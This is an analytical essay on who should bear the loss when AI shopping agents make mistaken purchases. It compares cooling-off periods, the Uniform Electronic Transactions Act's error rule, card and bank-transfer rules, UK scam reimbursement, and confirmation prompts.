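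Lists of approved sellers keep an agent away from fake shops, but they don't stop a genuine airline from adding insurance. They also favour large, well-known sellers, so a regulator that made the lists compulsory would protect those companies from competition. Limits can replace most questions about small purchases, but when an agent reaches a limit, the user still has to decide whether to go further.

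### Time to undo a purchase

A reversal window is a period after an action in which the user can undo it at no cost. Many laws already provide one, usually called a cooling-off period. EU buyers, for example, have 14 days to cancel an online purchase, and American buyers generally have three business days to cancel a sale made in their home. The user doesn't have to answer a question beforehand, but does have to notice the problem and act in time.

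Few people seem to use some of these rights. In a 2014 study, Jeff Sovern surveyed American sellers whose customers had a legal right to cancel, and most reported that customers rarely or never did so. Sellers who explained the right aloud as well as in writing tended to report more cancellations, which suggests that some customers had missed the written notice. But many buyers may not have cancelled because they were happy with their purchases, and sellers have some reason to understate cancellations.

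By contrast, researchers at the University of Bamberg estimated that Germans sent back about a quarter of the parcels they ordered online in 2021. These shoppers could see what had arrived and return it easily. They would also notice an unwanted kettle bought by an agent, but might not notice an unwanted subscription for months. A rule could require the agent to list its purchases before the return window closes and to arrange any return itself.

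A window can be worthwhile even if most people fail to use it. On a $100 purchase, again with a 0.2 per cent chance that the agent has bought the wrong thing, the window saves an average of 6 cents if users catch and return 30 per cent of the wrong purchases. The plain confirmation prompt would save 9 cents but cost about 55 cents in time and wrong refusals. Returns also cost money, since sellers pay for damaged stock and pass some of that on in their prices, but this cost arises mainly when somebody returns something.

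For ordinary goods, a window can therefore replace the question. For other actions, that depends on whether anybody can reverse them.

| Action | How a rule could create a reversal window |
|---|---|
| Buying a kettle | Require free returns |
| Deleting files | Require the agent to move them to a folder from which the user can restore them |
| Sending an email | Delay sending; once the email has arrived, the sender can't make people forget it |
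| Making an instant bank transfer | Delay the transfer; afterwards the bank has to ask for the money back |
| Booking a flight or a room for fixed dates | Require a short period of free cancellation, at some cost to the seller |
| Sending a passport number | None, because the recipient may already have copied it |

The United States already has such a rule for flights. When a customer books directly with an airline at least seven days before departure, the airline must either let them cancel without penalty within 24 hours or hold the fare for 24 hours. A similar rule in Europe would let the employee undo the mistaken £180 flight booking, if somebody checked it the same day.

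### The American rule on electronic errors

Another approach is to release the user from a bad contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law on electronic contracts that 49 American states have adopted. Section 10 lets a person escape the effects of some mistakes, and many commentators have suggested it as a remedy when an agent buys the wrong thing.

In the version printed in the Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, a person may cancel the effect of an electronic record if three conditions hold:

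- the person made an error while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person";
- that electronic agent gave the person no opportunity to prevent or correct the error;
- on learning of the error, the person promptly notifies the other side, takes reasonable steps to return anything received, and has not benefited from it.

An "electronic agent" here can be any software that acts without a person reviewing each step, such as an ordinary online checkout. Suppose a shopper means to order 10 mugs but types 100, and the shop's website takes the order without showing a review page. The shopper can cancel the order, even if the shop's terms say otherwise, because the parties can't contract out of the rule.

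Now suppose the shopper's own AI agent orders the 100 mugs. This time, software acting for the buyer has made the error, so on a plain reading the rule doesn't apply.

Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read section 10 more broadly, as letting customers reverse a mistaken order by their own shopping agent if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the mistake. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* is more cautious. It notes that the Act generally binds users to what their software does, and concludes only that section 10 "may be relevant" when an agent misunderstands a prompt.

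The official comment on the model law is strong evidence against the broad reading. As reprinted in Colorado Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* (2002), it limits the rule to "errors made by individuals" and leaves software errors to other provisions. In one of its examples, a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own system changes the order to 1,000. The comment treats this as a "change", so the buyer would need to rely on an agreed security procedure or the general law of mistake.

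Supporters of the broad reading could answer that a shopping agent belongs to its provider and is therefore the agent of "another person", but the error would still have to be the user's. The shop would also lose the sale because somebody else's software hadn't asked its user a question, which the shop couldn't control. The comment says the rule gives the party using the software an incentive to build in safeguards, which makes little sense if an innocent shop bears the loss.

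The result might depend on the state. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (1999) refers to the electronic agent "of a person", which could include the user's own. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* covers an error "made in dealing with" another person's agent, without specifying who must have made it. Maryland has a separate rule, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Electronic error*, that protects consumers from unintended messages and doesn't mention the other side's agent. But that rule belongs to a law about software and digital information, so it probably wouldn't help with mugs. Stern and Greenwood acknowledge that the practical effects of the Act's error rules are "largely untested".

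A less discussed part of section 10 may prove more useful. If both sides have agreed to a security procedure and only one follows it, that side can avoid the effects of an error the procedure would have caught, whether a person or a machine made it. For example, if a buyer and a seller agreed to check signed payment instructions and the seller didn't, the buyer might be able to cancel an order that exceeded the signed limit. A court could reach that result without stretching the wording much, though the rule covers only changes and errors in what the parties send each other.

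Even the broad reading wouldn't help a user who had approved the order. The official comment recommends confirmation screens to sellers as a way to avoid cancellations, and the rule requires only an opportunity to correct the error. Stern and Greenwood advise that a customer who doesn't use that opportunity has arguably adopted the transaction. A provider who follows their advice gains legal protection by asking for confirmation, whether or not anybody reads the question.

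### Who pays when the payment was authorised

American payment law protects users of agents unevenly. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the law presumes a transfer from a bank account, including a debit card payment, was authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make it, even if the agent then exceeded the consumer's wishes. Credit card customers are better able to dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Neither rule clearly covers a purchase in which the seller delivers exactly what an agent ordered by mistake.

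Card networks haven't filled this gap. Chargeflow (2026), which sells dispute-management services, reports that Visa's October 2026 rules add duties for agent platforms but no separate rules for disputes about agents' purchases. Wagman doubts that private standards will ever settle the matter, because every company that helps write them would prefer someone else to bear the loss.

Wagman suggests placing the loss on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. That would usually be the provider if its agent misread a clear date, and the seller if a misleading page caused the mistake. If the user only asked for "somewhere nice", it would probably be the user. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a simpler proposal from a New York enforcement attorney, who told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss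 when their software exceeds its instructions.

Under a liability rule, users have little to do until something goes wrong, but they then have to notice the loss, make a claim and show what they had asked for. Many won't bother for a £15 loss. A small provider might also be unable to pay a large claim, so a regulator might need to require insurance.

### Reimbursing people who approved the payment

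The UK already makes firms compensate customers for payments the customers approved themselves. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so both have a reason to stop the fraud. The customer may have to cover the first £100.

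A bank can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, but it has to prove this, and ignoring a warning isn't always enough. It can't use this exception against a customer whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

According to the Payment Systems Regulator, victims recovered about £112 million in the rule's first nine months, or 88 per cent of the money lost in claims under it. In 2023, when reimbursement was largely voluntary, victims of such scams recovered about 67 per cent. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of payments, but the rule seems to have moved a good deal of the loss from customers to firms.

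The refund rule hasn't clearly reduced fraud. UK Finance reported that losses from these scams rose by 12 per cent in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, although the number of cases fell by 8 per cent. The fall in cases is mildly reassuring for anyone who feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. But many other things affect fraud, so neither figure isolates the effect of the rule.

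The scheme wouldn't help the employee whose agent books the wrong hotel, because it excludes card payments and disputes with genuine sellers. It is also unclear whether it would cover a payment made because a fake website deceived only the agent. But a regulator could copy its structure for agents' mistakes, with a small deductible, an exception for gross negligence, and the burden of proof on the provider.

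### When a click shifts the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a pattern in accidents involving automation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for an accident, even with little control over it, and so protect the technology and its makers. Elish's cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

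A person who approves an agent's purchase could be in the same position. The agent chooses the hotel, and the provider designs the screen and decides what to leave out. The user only taps once, and the provider records the tap. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, records each purchase the user authorised, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Such a record protects the user if the agent later buys something different, but it also helps the provider argue that the user accepted a mistake.

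This worry is serious, but it doesn't justify rejecting confirmation steps, because lawmakers can decide what a click proves. British banks have to repay scam victims who passed every security check. Under EU payment law, a record that somebody used a customer's card or app doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. Regulators could similarly provide that a user's approval doesn't excuse the provider when the agent departed from the user's recorded instructions, unless the approval request clearly described the departure.

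Such a rule would also improve the questions. A provider that can't use approval as a defence benefits from asking a question only if the question prevents losses, so it would have reason to drop useless questions and write better ones. But some careless users would get refunds they hardly deserve, and other users would pay for them through higher prices. A £50 deductible would discourage the most careless approvals without exposing anyone to the loss of a whole holiday.

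Liability therefore complements a confirmation step and could replace it for small purchases, where a refund puts the user back in much the same position. It can't replace the step for the passport number, because money is a poor remedy for a disclosure that might lead to identity theft years later, and the user might never find out which recipient leaked the number. An automatic check of the recipient would protect the employee better, followed by a question if the software doesn't recognise the recipient.

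Asking for confirmation can also cost travellers less than an alternative that looks more protective. Suppose the refundable version of the £420 hotel room costs £20 more. If two bookings in 1,000 are wrong, the right to cancel saves at most 84p per booking on average, so requiring agents to book refundable rooms instead of asking would leave most travellers worse off.
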